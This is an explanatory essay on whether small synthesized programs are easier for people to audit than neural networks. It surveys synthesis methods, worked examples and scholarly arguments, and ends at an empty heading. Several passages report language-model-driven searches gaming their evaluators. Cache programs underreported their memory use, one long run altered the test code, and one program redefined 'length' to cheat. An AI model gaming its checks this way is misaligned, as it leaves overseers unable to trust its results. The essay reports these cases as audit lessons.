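# Are small synthesized programs easier for humans to audit than neural networks?

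## What is compared, and what an audit requires

Most machine learning systems store what they learn in a neural network, a large collection of numbers that no person wrote. Some produce a computer program instead, often a short one. Designers of these systems commonly cite legibility as a reason to prefer them, saying that anyone who reads code can check the program. Whether people can check these programs more easily than networks depends partly on the programs and partly on what checking involves.

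A neural network does simple arithmetic in layers. The first layer takes in numbers (the pixels of an image, the position and speed of a car), multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The next layer does the same with the results, using its own weights, and the last layer's results are the output. Training starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them in many small steps until the outputs on a set of examples are close to the desired ones. Some networks have a few dozen weights, while one of the language models that Nguyen and Trinh (2026) fitted onto four graphics cards in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* has 125 billion parameters.

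A synthesized program is code that a machine found by search, learning or generation. Its parts are operations with known meanings, such as "if", "add" or "take the last element". Chaudhuri's *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* describes a one-line program, learned by a system called NEAR, that decides from tracking data when two laboratory mice are sniffing each other. In words, they are sniffing if the distance between them is small, or otherwise if their accelerations differ little. The program's accuracy was 0.87, against 0.89 for a neural network on the same task. The code also contains nine fitted numbers, which this description omits.

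### How a machine comes to write a program

The oldest way to synthesize a program is to search for one. An engineer first designs a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language whose operations suit one kind of task. *Programming by Examples* (Gulwani and Jain, 2017) describes the languages behind Flash Fill, the Excel feature that completes a column after the user has typed an entry or two. A simplified version has three operations, which join pieces of text, extract the text between two positions, and supply fixed text. If the user turns "evan" into "evan@cs.colorado.edu", a fitting program joins the input to the fixed text "@cs.colorado.edu". The simplest search tries every program in the language, smallest first, and keeps those that reproduce the examples. Faster methods also work backwards from the desired output and split the problem into smaller ones.

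Inductive logic programming (ILP) searches for logical rules instead. The user supplies examples and background knowledge (definitions the rules may use). *Inductive logic programming at 30* (Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the system learns to find the last letter of a word from three examples, where "inductive" gives e, "logic" gives c and "programming" gives g. The background knowledge defines the head of a list (its first element), the tail (everything after the head) and the empty list. From the examples and these definitions, an ILP system can learn two rules: if the tail of a list is empty, the answer is the head, and the answer for the tail is also the answer for the whole list. Because the second rule refers to the relation it defines, this two-line program works for words of any length.

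Distillation trains a simpler model to imitate a network that already works. It is commonly used for policies, the rules by which an agent chooses an action in each situation. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) first let the expert network act and record what it does in each state. They fit the simpler model, called the student, to those records, let it act, and look up what the expert would have done in the states the student reached. They add those cases to the data, fit the student again, and repeat. Without the added cases, the student would have no data for the states that its mistakes lead to and the expert never reaches.

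The newest approach is to have a language model write the code. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, sampled up to 2,048 Python programs per puzzle from a fine-tuned model and kept those that reproduced the puzzle's examples. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, keeps a population of programs, scores each with an evaluator that the user usually supplies, and repeatedly gives some of the better ones to a language model to modify (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). Such programs can use anything in a general-purpose language, so an auditor can't rely on knowing only a few operations, as an auditor of a Flash Fill program can.

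### Why a program that fits can still be wrong

Code has an exact meaning, but a synthesized program still needs an audit after a machine has checked it against the examples, because the examples rarely settle what the program should be. *Towards Bottom-Up Enumeration in miniKanren via Pruning and Memoization* (2026) uses the examples 2 → 4, 3 → 9 and 4 → 16, which suggest squaring. But x² + (x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) fits them just as well, and at 5 it gives 31 instead of 25.

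In real synthesis tasks, many programs can fit the user's examples. For one task in *Programming Not Only by Example* (2017), finding the median of a list of numbers, the search space held 71,211 programs, and 1,663 of them agreed with the user's single example. The paper also includes a user study in which developers saw each candidate program along with its intermediate values. Eleven of them used examples to steer a synthesizer towards a program that counts the non-empty lines of a text. All eleven eventually accepted a program, but three of the accepted programs were wrong.

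The problem remains even if we choose the shortest program that fits the examples. Gulwani and Jain consider a user who wants to extract the year from "Missing page numbers, 1993". "Take the first number" and "take the last number" are equally short and both work here, but only the second works on "64-67, 1995". On 300 test tasks, the shortest program that fit one example was correct 2.4% of the time, and the shortest that fit four was correct 94.4% of the time. With a ranking function trained on real tasks, those figures were 69.2% and 98.6%, so whether a synthesized program is correct may depend heavily on a ranking that isn't visible in the program.

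Programs written by language models can still fit every example and be wrong. Li and colleagues found in 2024 that about 9% of the generated programs that fitted all of a puzzle's examples failed on the new input. Nguyen and Trinh used a 2026 model on a harder set of puzzles and collected 344 programs. Of these, 98 reproduced every example, and 76 of those 98 were right on the new input. Fitting the examples is good evidence that a program is right, but in the second study more than a fifth of the programs that fitted them were wrong.

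All this would matter less if people gave plenty of well-chosen examples. Hocquette, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Teach Machines to Code?*, tested whether they do. They recruited 39 people, 25 of them with a background in computer science, and described six list operations in words, such as returning the last element or saying whether a list is in ascending order. Participants could write up to ten examples to teach a computer each operation. The researchers then trained three ILP systems, one Bayesian system and a language model for code on each person's examples. They tested the resulting programs on 2,000 new cases, where guessing gives 50%, and kept the score of whichever system did best. For comparison, a researcher who knew the systems wrote a reference set of examples.

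With the reference set, at least one system learned every operation perfectly. The participants' examples gave these mean accuracies:

| Operation | No computer science background | Computer science background |
|---|---|---|
| Last element | 89% | 93% |
| Length | 100% | 94% |
| Append a number | 95% | 95% |
| Largest element | 96% | 79% |
| Drop the first k elements | 92% | 66% |
| Is the list sorted? | 85% | 74% |

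The differences between the two groups were not statistically significant. The averages also don't show that most sets of examples led either to a perfect program or to one no better than guessing. On the sorting question, three of the 25 participants with a computer science background produced a perfect program, and none of the participants without that background did.

Some participants misunderstood an operation or made slips, but the shortfall remained when Hocquette and colleagues removed the faulty examples. Too few examples does not explain it either, since participants gave between six and seven on average for the largest element and the reference set had three. However, their lists were shorter and contained smaller numbers, which makes a wrong rule more likely to fit by coincidence. One person taught "last element" with two lists of length four, and a system learned "fourth element".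 Another gave sorted lists that all began with 0 or 1, and a system learned that a list is sorted if its first element is less than 2. With only two examples per operation, the examples from both groups did significantly worse than lists drawn uniformly at random.

The study probably overstates the difficulty for someone who works with a synthesizer interactively, because its participants never saw a result and could not add an example to correct one. It also understates the difficulty in one respect, because an ordinary user has one system, not the best of five picked afterwards. One point in the study favours programs, since anyone who reads "fourth element" where "last element" should be will see the mistake at once.

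When the search maximises a score instead of fitting examples, the score can be unreliable. *Vulcan* (2025) describes fifty programs that a language model wrote to manage a cache, a small fast memory that must keep discarding items. The programs stored extra data about each item and consistently underreported how much. The evaluator's scores still showed the search improving on a standard method by 3% to 5.1%. The researchers found the flaw by reading the code. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports two quite different programs that exploited the same gap in the evaluator's checks, and a long run in which the search eventually altered the test code.

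### Four things an auditor may need to do

An audit examines a system to establish what it will do and whether it has faults, including faults nobody has pointed out. People who call a model easy to audit may be referring to any of four abilities.

An auditor may need to work out a single output by following the model's steps on a given input. Interpretability research calls the ease of doing this simulatability, and ILP researchers measure something close to it when they test how accurately people apply a program after briefly studying it. An auditor may also need to read the whole model. Kohler and colleagues take this distinction from the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton, and use running time to approximate the effort of the first task and file size to approximate that of the second. The two can differ greatly for a decision tree, which leads from question to question until it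 reaches an answer. One answer may take ten questions even if the tree has thousands of branches, and following that path tells an auditor nothing about the rest.

Summarising the behaviour is harder still, because the auditor has to describe what the system does across its inputs, briefly enough to reason with. Someone can understand every line of a program and still be unable to do this, because the behaviour depends on how the lines combine and, for a policy, on how its actions change the inputs it receives next. To find a fault that nobody has pointed out, the auditor also needs an idea of what the system should do, and has to search for cases where it does something else. A summary may not help much in that search, because it leaves out exceptions and faults are often exceptions.

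Success at one of these tasks therefore does not imply success at the next, even in the following example, which is about as favourable to the auditor as a learned program gets.

### One small program, from a single output to a hidden fault

Gymnasium's *Mountain Car* is a standard exercise for learning agents. A car starts in a valley and has to reach a flag on the hill to the right. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it has to rock back and forth to gain speed. Positions run from −1.2 to 0.6, with the valley floor near −0.52 and the flag at 0.5. The car starts at rest between −0.6 and −0.4, and at each step the policy can push the car left, push it right or do nothing. The attempt ends after 200 steps.

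Kohler and colleagues print a policy for this task in what they call unfolded form, with every calculation written out in ordinary Python instead of hidden behind a call to a library. With p for the position and v for the velocity (negative when the car moves left), it computes three scores:

- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- do nothing: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.630
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

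The largest score decides the action. Working out a single output takes a minute with a calculator:

| State | Push left | Do nothing | Push right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = −0.5, v = 0 | 0.0905 | −0.5275 | 0.4355 | right |
| p = −0.5, v = −0.01 | 0.399 | −0.753 | 0.353 | left |

Reading the whole is no harder, because three sums and two comparisons are all there is. (Drawn as a diagram, the same sums would be a neural network with a single layer, so the line between the two forms is not sharp at this size.)

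The car's behavior is less obvious, because none of the three lines states a strategy and the reader has to derive one. Setting the scores for left and right equal and solving for v shows that left scores higher than right when v is below 0.0443p + 0.0133. At position −0.5 this threshold is about −0.0088, so the program pushes left if the car is moving left faster than that, and right otherwise. Doing nothing scores highest only at high speeds or close to the flag. Overall, the program pushes roughly the way the car is moving, which is the sensible way to build up a swing.

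An auditor who stopped there would probably approve the program. But the formulas show that near the flag, beyond a position of about 0.412, "push right" never gets the largest score. If a car is at 0.45 and moving right at 0.01, the program pushes it left, and it rolls back at about 0.48. By Gymnasium's equations of motion, the car would have reached the flag in six steps with no push. This may do no harm in practice, because a car that starts at −0.5 swings left once and then enters this last stretch at a velocity of about 0.03, fast enough to pass the flag whatever the program does.

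The program has a worse fault near the start of the journey. Suppose the car starts at rest at −0.41, inside the permitted range. The program pushes right, and the car climbs slowly, drifts past the point near −0.386 where the push balances gravity, stops at about −0.363 and slides back. According to the summary, the program should now push left to build up the swing. But on this stretch it pushes left only if the car is moving left at 0.0027 or more, and the car's speed never exceeds about 0.002. The program therefore pushes right at all 200 steps, and the car rocks back and forth until time runs out. The same happens from every starting point between about −0.42 and −0.40, a tenth of the permitted range. Rounding in the printed coefficients is far too small to cause this.

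The fault is that the policy only roughly follows the rule of pushing the way the car is moving. A policy that always did so would get the car out of the valley. To find the fault by reading, an auditor has to combine the three formulas with the equations of motion, which are not in the policy, and trace a slow car's movement for dozens of steps. Someone who ran the program from a few hundred random starting points would also find the fault, without reading the code.

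## The case that learned programs are legible by construction

The fault in the Mountain Car program is hard to notice, but once someone suspects it, they need only the three formulas and the equations of motion to work out which starting points fail and why. People who call learned programs legible by construction have this kind of checking in mind. An auditor can trace any output back to the lines that produced it, and every line uses operations that were defined before the program was learned.

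In principle, anyone can trace the output of a neural network by doing the arithmetic, just as they can trace a program's. Advocates argue that the program is easier to understand because its intermediate results are things like a distance or a count, while a network's have no names and rarely match any human concept. Chaudhuri describes interpreting a learned program as "reading its code step by step and understanding the semantics" of the language's basic operations.

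The DSL also helps, because it limits what a program can do. If the language offers only arithmetic and comparisons on current sensor readings, no program written in it can read a clock or use past readings. An auditor can also check whether a lending program uses the applicant's postcode by searching the code for it. If the postcode isn't there, it has no direct effect. In a typical network every input has some weight, so the auditor has to work out how much each one matters.

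Linear formulas and shallow decision trees share many of these advantages. Chaudhuri prefers programs because those older models do poorly on complex tasks, whereas even a short program can express a complicated calculation if its language is rich enough.

### A racing controller found by search

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards for its actions. The main task was to drive a car in TORCS, a racing simulator. At each step the controller reads 29 sensors and sets the steering and acceleration.

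The researchers first write a sketch, a template that every candidate program must follow. It lets a program choose between PID controllers, which engineers use in devices such as cruise control, by testing conditions on the sensor readings. A PID controller compares a reading with a target and adds three terms, based on the present error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change. The sketch doesn't specify the sensors, conditions or constants.

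Searching directly for the program with the highest reward works badly, because a small change in the code can turn a good lap into a crash. Verma and colleagues therefore use a neural network as a guide:

1. They train a network to drive, using ordinary deep reinforcement learning.
2. The network drives a lap while they record the sensor readings and its actions.
3. They generate programs that roughly imitate those actions, let them drive, and start from the one with the highest reward.
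4. They try programs with a similar structure, shorter ones first, fit the constants of each, and keep the program whose actions are closest to the network's.
5. As in Kohler and colleagues' distillation, they add the situations that the current program meets on a lap of its own to the data. They repeat the last two steps until the reward stops improving.

Without a network to imitate, the search found a program that took more than two minutes per lap on the easier of two tracks, but in twelve hours it found none that could finish on the harder one. Without the sketch, it found no program that could finish on either track.

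The acceleration program for the harder track fits on three lines. If the car is within 0.001 of the track's centre line, the target engine speed is 0.44, and otherwise it is 0.40. The acceleration is then the sum of:

- 3.97 × (target − current engine speed)
- 0.01 × (the sum of the last five differences between target and engine speed)
- 48.79 × (previous engine speed − current engine speed)

A reader can see from this program that only two of the 29 sensors matter and that the two branches differ only in their target. The last term dominates whenever the engine speed is changing. A rise of 0.01 since the previous reading lowers the acceleration by 0.49, while a steady engine speed 0.01 below the target raises it by only 0.04.

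The purpose of the condition is less clear. Track position runs from −1 at one edge to 1 at the other, so on a track ten metres wide the higher target applies in a strip about a centimetre across. This branch might almost never run. It could also run often on long straights, because the steering program that goes with it aims for the exact centre and the car may settle into the strip there. The condition would then mean "go faster on straights". A reader can't tell from the code alone how often that happens. When Verma and colleagues banned conditions from the search, the resulting program was six seconds slower per lap on this track, which suggests that the branch has some effect.

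The programs drove more slowly than the networks, by 13% on the easier track and 45% on the harder one. But on four tracks that the controllers had not been trained on, the programs finished every race and the networks crashed every time.

Verma and colleagues offer no comparable measurement for legibility. They write that interpretability is a qualitative metric and "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments". Decades earlier, the computer scientist Donald Michie had proposed testing whether people perform better after a machine teaches them its rule. Verma and colleagues instead call their policies "human-readable by construction" and print examples. They use the language and the sketch to express what they consider interpretable. On this account, designers make a program legible by choosing its form before the search, which must then stay within that form. Much of the legibility also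 comes from the human-written sketch, since a control engineer will recognise a PID controller at once.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

The best-known argument for readable models concerns high-stakes decisions such as bail and medical treatment. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to the common practice of keeping an opaque model and adding a simpler one to explain it. If the explanation always agreed with the original model, nobody would need the original. So it must sometimes disagree, and an explanation that is right for 90% of cases is wrong for the other 10%, with no indication of which cases those are.

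An explanation can also predict the original model's outputs well but misdescribe how it works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated the score with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so the approximation could depend on race even if COMPAS never used it.

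This argument supports synthesized programs only when the program replaces the network. Verma and colleagues' program does the driving itself, so an auditor who reads it is reading the actual controller. If the network kept driving and the program served as its explanation, Rudin's objection would apply. The two behave differently. On the easier track, the network's steering commands varied more than four times as much as the program's.

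Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. Her claim is about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and prior offences. Simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on such data after it is carefully prepared. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models to find and correct errors in the data.

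CORELS, an algorithm that learns short lists of rules, shows what such a model can look like. It minimises the share of training cases that the list gets wrong plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, a rule stays only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. For data from Broward County in Florida, the result was:

- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
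- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

According to Rudin, this list and COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, have similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions on these data. A reader can also quickly see what is objectionable about the list, which predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences.

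However, COMPAS was designed by experts by hand and is not a neural network, and Rudin thinks it would probably be readable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that three rules can match a complicated score on tabular data, but not that a program can match a network at driving. Chaudhuri, who also favours learned programs, says that interpretability often conflicts with performance, and the racing results fit that view better than they fit Rudin's claim. Rudin concedes that readable models take more expertise to build and often require solving hard optimisation problems, but thinks the extra effort is worthwhile where a flawed model could do serious harm.

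### Mathematicians who learned from a found program

FunSearch, a predecessor of AlphaEvolve, gives better evidence that people can learn from code that a machine found. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes its use on the cap set problem, which is to find how large a cap set can be. A cap set is a collection of lists of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists sum to a multiple of 3 in every position.

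People wrote most of the program. Their part sorts all the lists by a priority score and adds them one at a time, leaving out any that would break the rule. The language model writes only the function that computes the score. Whatever it writes, the result is a valid cap set, though possibly a small one. For n = 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists, up from the previous record of 496. The researchers then simplified the code by hand until they had an explicit description of the set.

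Reading the code was more useful in a related problem, finding how fast the largest cap set grows as n increases. Each extra digit multiplies its size by roughly a constant, and FunSearch found a program that raised the best proven lower bound on that constant from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed in the code that the function handled the twelve coordinates in four groups of three. They confirmed that rotating the entries within any group left the resulting set unchanged, then searched only for sets with this symmetry. Because there are far fewer of those, the search could reach higher dimensions, and the bound rose to 2.2202, a larger gain than the original program had produced.

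They also read the programs that FunSearch wrote for bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and must go into as few bins as possible. A standard method puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room. Several of FunSearch's programs do this only if the item fits very tightly, and otherwise choose a bin with more space, which avoids leaving small gaps that nothing will fill. On one set of simulated problems with 100,000 items, FunSearch's method used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% more for the standard method.

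These readers were experts looking for ideas. They could test each idea by computer, and the evaluator had already checked that the set was valid, so a misreading would have wasted little more than their time. When Romera-Paredes and colleagues call the programs interpretable, they mean in comparison with a list of numbers. One of the sets contains 237,984 lists, and the program that generates it is a few lines long. That is a large advantage over reading the lists, but it doesn't show how easy the programs are to audit compared with a neural network.

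### What readers have taken from AlphaEvolve's code

AlphaEvolve has produced similar cases. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes a "generalizer mode" in which a program has to solve a problem for every size, which favours code that expresses a general pattern. One such program constructed Nikodym sets, which are sets in a finite space such that every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The program used complicated surfaces that were hard to analyse, and the researchers replaced them with simpler ones and some probabilistic reasoning. This gave them a better construction than AlphaEvolve's, and one of them, Terence Tao, wrote a separate paper about it.

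In "search mode", AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for a good object within a time limit. The researchers say these programs are not easy to interpret, and they studied the objects instead. They used search mode wherever they did not need readable or general solutions. When they wanted readable programs, they showed the system earlier solutions only for small sizes.

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve outside mathematics to write programs that predict how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors. The researchers read the simplest programs that predicted well, rather than the ones that predicted best, and treated the mechanisms in them as hypotheses about the players.

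Google also uses one of AlphaEvolve's programs to assign jobs to machines in its data centres. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* (2025) prints the function in full. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is −(c + m + m/c + c/m), and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so machines score higher when the job would take similar shares of both resources. The first two terms are smaller when a machine has more free capacity, which also raises its score. For a job that needs 4 processors and 16 GB of memory, a machine with 16 processors and 64 GB free scores −2.5, and one with exactly 4 processors and 16 GB free scores −4.

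According to the white paper, Google chose this function over a deep reinforcement learning approach because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug and predict. This supports Rudin's claim about accuracy in at least one industrial case, although the paper gives no figures for the comparison. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the function had been in use for more than a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. AlphaEvolve is now a commercial product, and InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) still describes its output as human-readable code.

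### Short code, honest names and good judgement

All this assumes that the program is short. In the talk *FunSearch*, Fawzi (2026), one of the system's developers, lists the search for "short" programs among the reasons the method worked. FunSearch evolved at most 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed eleven mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and ran more than 2,300 experiments. Some of the programs were over 1,000 lines long. The mathematicians judged a run's progress mostly by the scores, the objects the programs had built and pictures of those objects. They used AI-written summaries to decide which programs to examine more closely. They had reason to be careful because programs often cheated, in one case by defining a new kind of list and changing what "length" meant for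 it.

Evolved programs can also become harder to read as the search goes on. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 runs of four systems of this kind. In the mathematical tasks, the best program typically had a third more lines and 70% more numerical constants than the program the search started from. The most common type of edit adjusted these constants, and a reader can learn very little from a bare number in the code.

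The argument also assumes that variable names are accurate. In Google's scheduling function, the two shares are called "cpu_residual" and "mem_residual". A residual is normally what is left over, but these variables hold the share that the job would use up. A hurried reader who trusted the names could easily think that the function favors machines with little capacity left after the job, when it favors machines with a lot. The code is only a few lines long, and reading the two definitions is enough to avoid the mistake.

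Finally, readers have to judge correctly what a program does. Verma and colleagues' appendix includes a program for Mountain Car that is even simpler than the one examined earlier. If sensor 0 reads less than 0.2498 and sensor 1 reads more than 0.0035, it takes action 0, and otherwise action 2. In the simulator, sensor 0 is the car's position, sensor 1 is its velocity, and actions 0 and 2 push it left and right. In the valley, the printed program therefore pushes left when the car is moving right faster than 0.0035, and right otherwise, including whenever the car is moving left. This mostly brakes the car, which never gets out of the valley and would score −200 on every attempt. The paper reports an average of −108 on this task for the better version of its method, so the printed program is probably a misprint. Reversing the second comparison gives a sensible strategy. Hardly anyone could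 find an error like this in a printed list of weights, which is an advantage of programs. But Verma and colleagues apparently missed it when they published the program as an example of a readable policy.

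## The case that symbolic form by itself adds little

Nobody could find the misprint in that Mountain Car program from the code alone, because it refers to sensors and actions only by number. Some researchers think this is typical, and that symbolic models look legible mostly because of the labels people attach to them.

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), John Wentworth makes this argument about causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to their effects.

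### The sprinkler diagram without its labels

In Wentworth's example, the season affects both the rain and the use of a garden sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. The left column of this table lists these relationships as five arrows. The middle column replaces the labels with random strings, and the right column uses the same arrows for another subject Wentworth suggests.

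| Pavement | Random strings | Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| season → sprinkler | xq4 → b7r | season → room temperature |
| season → rain | xq4 → m2k | season → exercise |
| sprinkler → wet | b7r → t9d | room temperature → sleep quality |
| rain → wet | m2k → t9d | exercise → sleep quality |
| wet → slippery | t9d → w3h | sleep quality → next day's productivity |

The mathematics is the same in all three columns. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, the sprinkler runs on 50% of days regardless of the rain, and the pavement is wet whenever either happens. The pavement is then dry on 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of days and wet on 60%. If we find it wet, the probability that it rained is 0.2/0.6, or one in three. If we then learn that the sprinkler ran, the probability of rain falls back to 20%, because the sprinkler alone would have wet the pavement. The same calculation gives one in three for m2k given t9d, and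 20% once we learn b7r, because no step uses the fact that m2k means rain.

Wentworth's argument runs as follows:

1. A system that uses the diagram behaves the same way whatever the labels are.
2. With random strings as labels, the model therefore keeps all its content, but it looks much less interpretable.
3. To understand it, a reader has to work out what each part corresponds to in the world.
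4. People who study neural networks face the same task, for instance when they find a neuron that responds to trees and need to check that it does so reliably.

Wentworth concludes that a node labelled "tree" is no easier to check than a neuron. Wentworth accepts that a causal model was never meant to connect its labels to real objects, but replies that interpretability is about making exactly this connection. We may even be lucky that neural networks are winning, Wentworth suggests, because nobody mistakes an unlabelled neuron for something they understand.

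This case depends heavily on this definition of interpretability. A commenter on the essay gave the example of a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. Anyone who reads the code can predict that it will miss bare trees in winter. Wentworth replied that the detector is not interpretable, because interpreting it as a tree detector is wrong. But the code is still useful to an auditor, who can read it and discover that the label is wrong. The auditor can do this because "green pixel" has a fixed meaning, whatever the detector is called.

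In a synthesized program, some names are more trustworthy than others. An operation called "add" does add, because the language's designer defined it that way. An input called "engine speed" is what it seems to be if an engineer connected the right sensor. But when a system invents a helper function during its search, it may name the function something like "f1", and a language model may choose a name that merely sounds right. Researchers have measured how much uninformative identifiers hinder readers. Wentworth's argument applies most strongly to these invented parts and is much weaker against a three-line controller whose operations and inputs all came from engineers.

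### How many parts there are, and who chose them

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the discussion of Wentworth's essay that its point is true and important but its title is too strong. He compares neural networks with probabilistic programs, which describe how data arise, including the role of chance. If a task takes 5 unlabelled parameters with a probabilistic program and 5,000 with a neural network, Byrnes thinks the program is obviously more interpretable. If it takes a trillion with the program and a quadrillion with the network, the program is still a thousand times smaller, but he thinks basically neither is interpretable.

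The sprinkler diagram shows why five parts are manageable even without labels. A reader who knows the five things it describes could match them to the random strings in 120 ways. Only two fit the arrows, because only the sprinkler and the rain have interchangeable positions, and the reader can tell them apart by their frequencies of 50% and 20%. Five parts also form only ten pairs that might interact, while 5,000 form about 12.5 million. But the reader has to know the subject, since the arrows fit the sleep example equally well.

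Another participant doubted that M would stay small. On this view, a flexible probabilistic program generally needs about as many parameters as a network. It needs far fewer only if people already understand the process well enough to constrain the model, as in some physics experiments, or if the data are so noisy that a simple model captures all the information in them. Byrnes likewise expects that probabilistic programs with general, human-level abilities would have billions of unlabelled parts. The reply about size therefore supports synthesized programs only to the extent that they stay small on hard tasks.

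The commenter xuan, an MIT doctoral student who works on probabilistic programming, gave a different reply. Xuan separates naming interpretability, which depends on whether the parts have informative names, from structural interpretability, which depends on how the parts fit together. Learned programs often lack good names, but most of the systems xuan knows of search a space of programs that people designed around human concepts, so the results combine those concepts. In work by Saad and colleagues on time series, for example, the building blocks include repeating patterns and linear trends. An analyst can find out whether a series probably repeats by checking the learned programs for the repeating block, whatever names the rest of the code uses.

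Researchers already use language models to restore readable names to deliberately garbled code, so xuan expects the models to help with the missing names. That would make programs easier to read, but Wentworth's warning would still apply, because a plausible name can be misleading, as in Google's scheduling function.

According to xuan, even very large symbolic models can be more interpretable than learned networks. The examples are the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan, which computes how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz, which simulates how epidemics spread. Such systems may be too complex for any one person to understand, but people designed them in parts and can study them one part at a time. A programmer can change how RenderMan treats glass without understanding how it treats hair.

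These examples count against the idea that every large model is equally opaque. But people wrote all three, and xuan concedes that program synthesis is "only in its infancy" at reproducing this human ability. Nothing pushes a search to divide a program into parts that suit a reader unless the language or the score rewards it. In replies to xuan, Byrnes accepts that a learned program for handwritten characters can be both useful and structurally interpretable. Byrnes worries about a learned model of the whole world, which might be a billion times more complicated and would have to include things like a physicist's hunches about which method to try. Byrnes doesn't see how anyone would automatically put English labels on those.

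### When the network is the easier one to read

Deep decision trees and unwieldy rule lists can be less transparent than a compact neural network, as Lipton (2018) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can take in all of it at once and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. People may disagree about what is reasonable, but Lipton thinks the limits of human capacity keep that disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. Any kind of model can grow too large to meet this standard, so Lipton concludes that linear models, rules and trees are not intrinsically interpretable.

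Suppose an alarm has 15 yes-or-no sensors and should go off when at least eight read yes. A decision tree that checks one sensor at a time can't reach an answer until it has found eight matching readings. Each answer takes at most 15 checks, but the complete tree has 12,870 paths. A single unit of a neural network can do the same job by adding the 15 inputs, each with a weight of 1, and comparing the sum with 7.5. Here the network is far easier to read. A program would be just as easy to read if it were written in a language with a counting operation, so the difference comes from the available operations, not from whether the model is symbolic.

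Lipton also describes a weaker kind of transparency, in which each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A model lacks this transparency if its inputs are anonymous or heavily processed, which is close to Wentworth's point about labels. Even with correct labels, a reader can misunderstand a number, such as Lipton's example of the link between flu and vaccination, which can change sign depending on the other inputs. Suppose that 80 of 100 old people and 20 of 100 young people have had the vaccine, and that it halves the risk of flu, from 20% to 10% for the old and from 2% to 1% for the young. A model that leaves out age will predict a flu risk of 8.2% for vaccinated people and 5.6% for the others. The label "vaccinated" is accurate, but a reader could easily conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

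Bashir, Bowling and Lelis point out in *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability* that one could define a DSL whose operations add layers and nodes to a neural network. Every network would then be a program in that language, with exactly defined operations and outputs that anyone could trace step by step, as advocates of learned programs promise. This would make no network easier to understand, so those properties can't be enough to make a program legible.

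Programs in the same language also vary in how readable they are. To test a measure of readability, Bashir and colleagues added useless code to policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game. One snippet orders any unit that can harvest resources to do so, unless it is a builder. Only builders can harvest, so the order is never carried out, but a reader has to know that rule to see that the snippet has no effect. The researchers then had one language model describe each policy in plain words and another rebuild the policy from the description. The more useless code they added, the less the rebuilt policy behaved like the original. This is indirect evidence about human readers, but in a separate part of the study people also rated some learned policies as less interpretable than others.

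Conversely, a network can contain an algorithm that people would recognise. *Deep learning as program synthesis* describes a small network that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Researchers found that it represents numbers as positions on circles and adds them by combining angles. But *Deep learning as program synthesis* notes that the parts of such a structure don't come labelled, so the researchers had to work out what they meant, which fits Wentworth's account of where the difficulty lies.

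A completely formal text can still be unreadable. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, published a proof, written with the AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about the zeros of a mathematical function. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It passed several independent checks. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Every symbol in the Lean code has an exact definition, but that doesn't make it possible for a person to follow the argument. Some programs are hard to predict even though they fit on a few lines, so size isn't the only obstacle.

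### Short programs that nobody can predict

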